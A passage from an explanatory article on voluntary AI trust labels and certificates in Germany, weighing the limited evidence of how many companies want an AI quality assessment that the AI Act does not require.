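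The grades may have discouraged some companies from using the label. A certificate such as Digicust's shows only that the product passed, while an AI Trust Label might show a D for transparency. If the label is voluntary, a company with mediocre grades can leave it off. Buyers could treat a missing label as a bad sign, but only once labels are common.

It is hard to judge how many companies would want a label if they could get one, because most of the evidence comes from organisations that sell assessments. TÜV SÜD says that many companies want a voluntary assessment. Kristina Sinemus, Hesse's digital minister, said in July 2026 that AI quality and compliance were "becoming a real business case" as the AI Act gradually took effect, but her state co-founded AIQ. The market was also small in the label's early years. In December 2023, VDE cited official figures showing that only 12 percent of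 companies used AI.

Digicust's certificate is stronger evidence than any of these statements, because a small company went through an assessment that the law did not require. It shows that such demand exists, but one startup is too few to tell how widespread it is.
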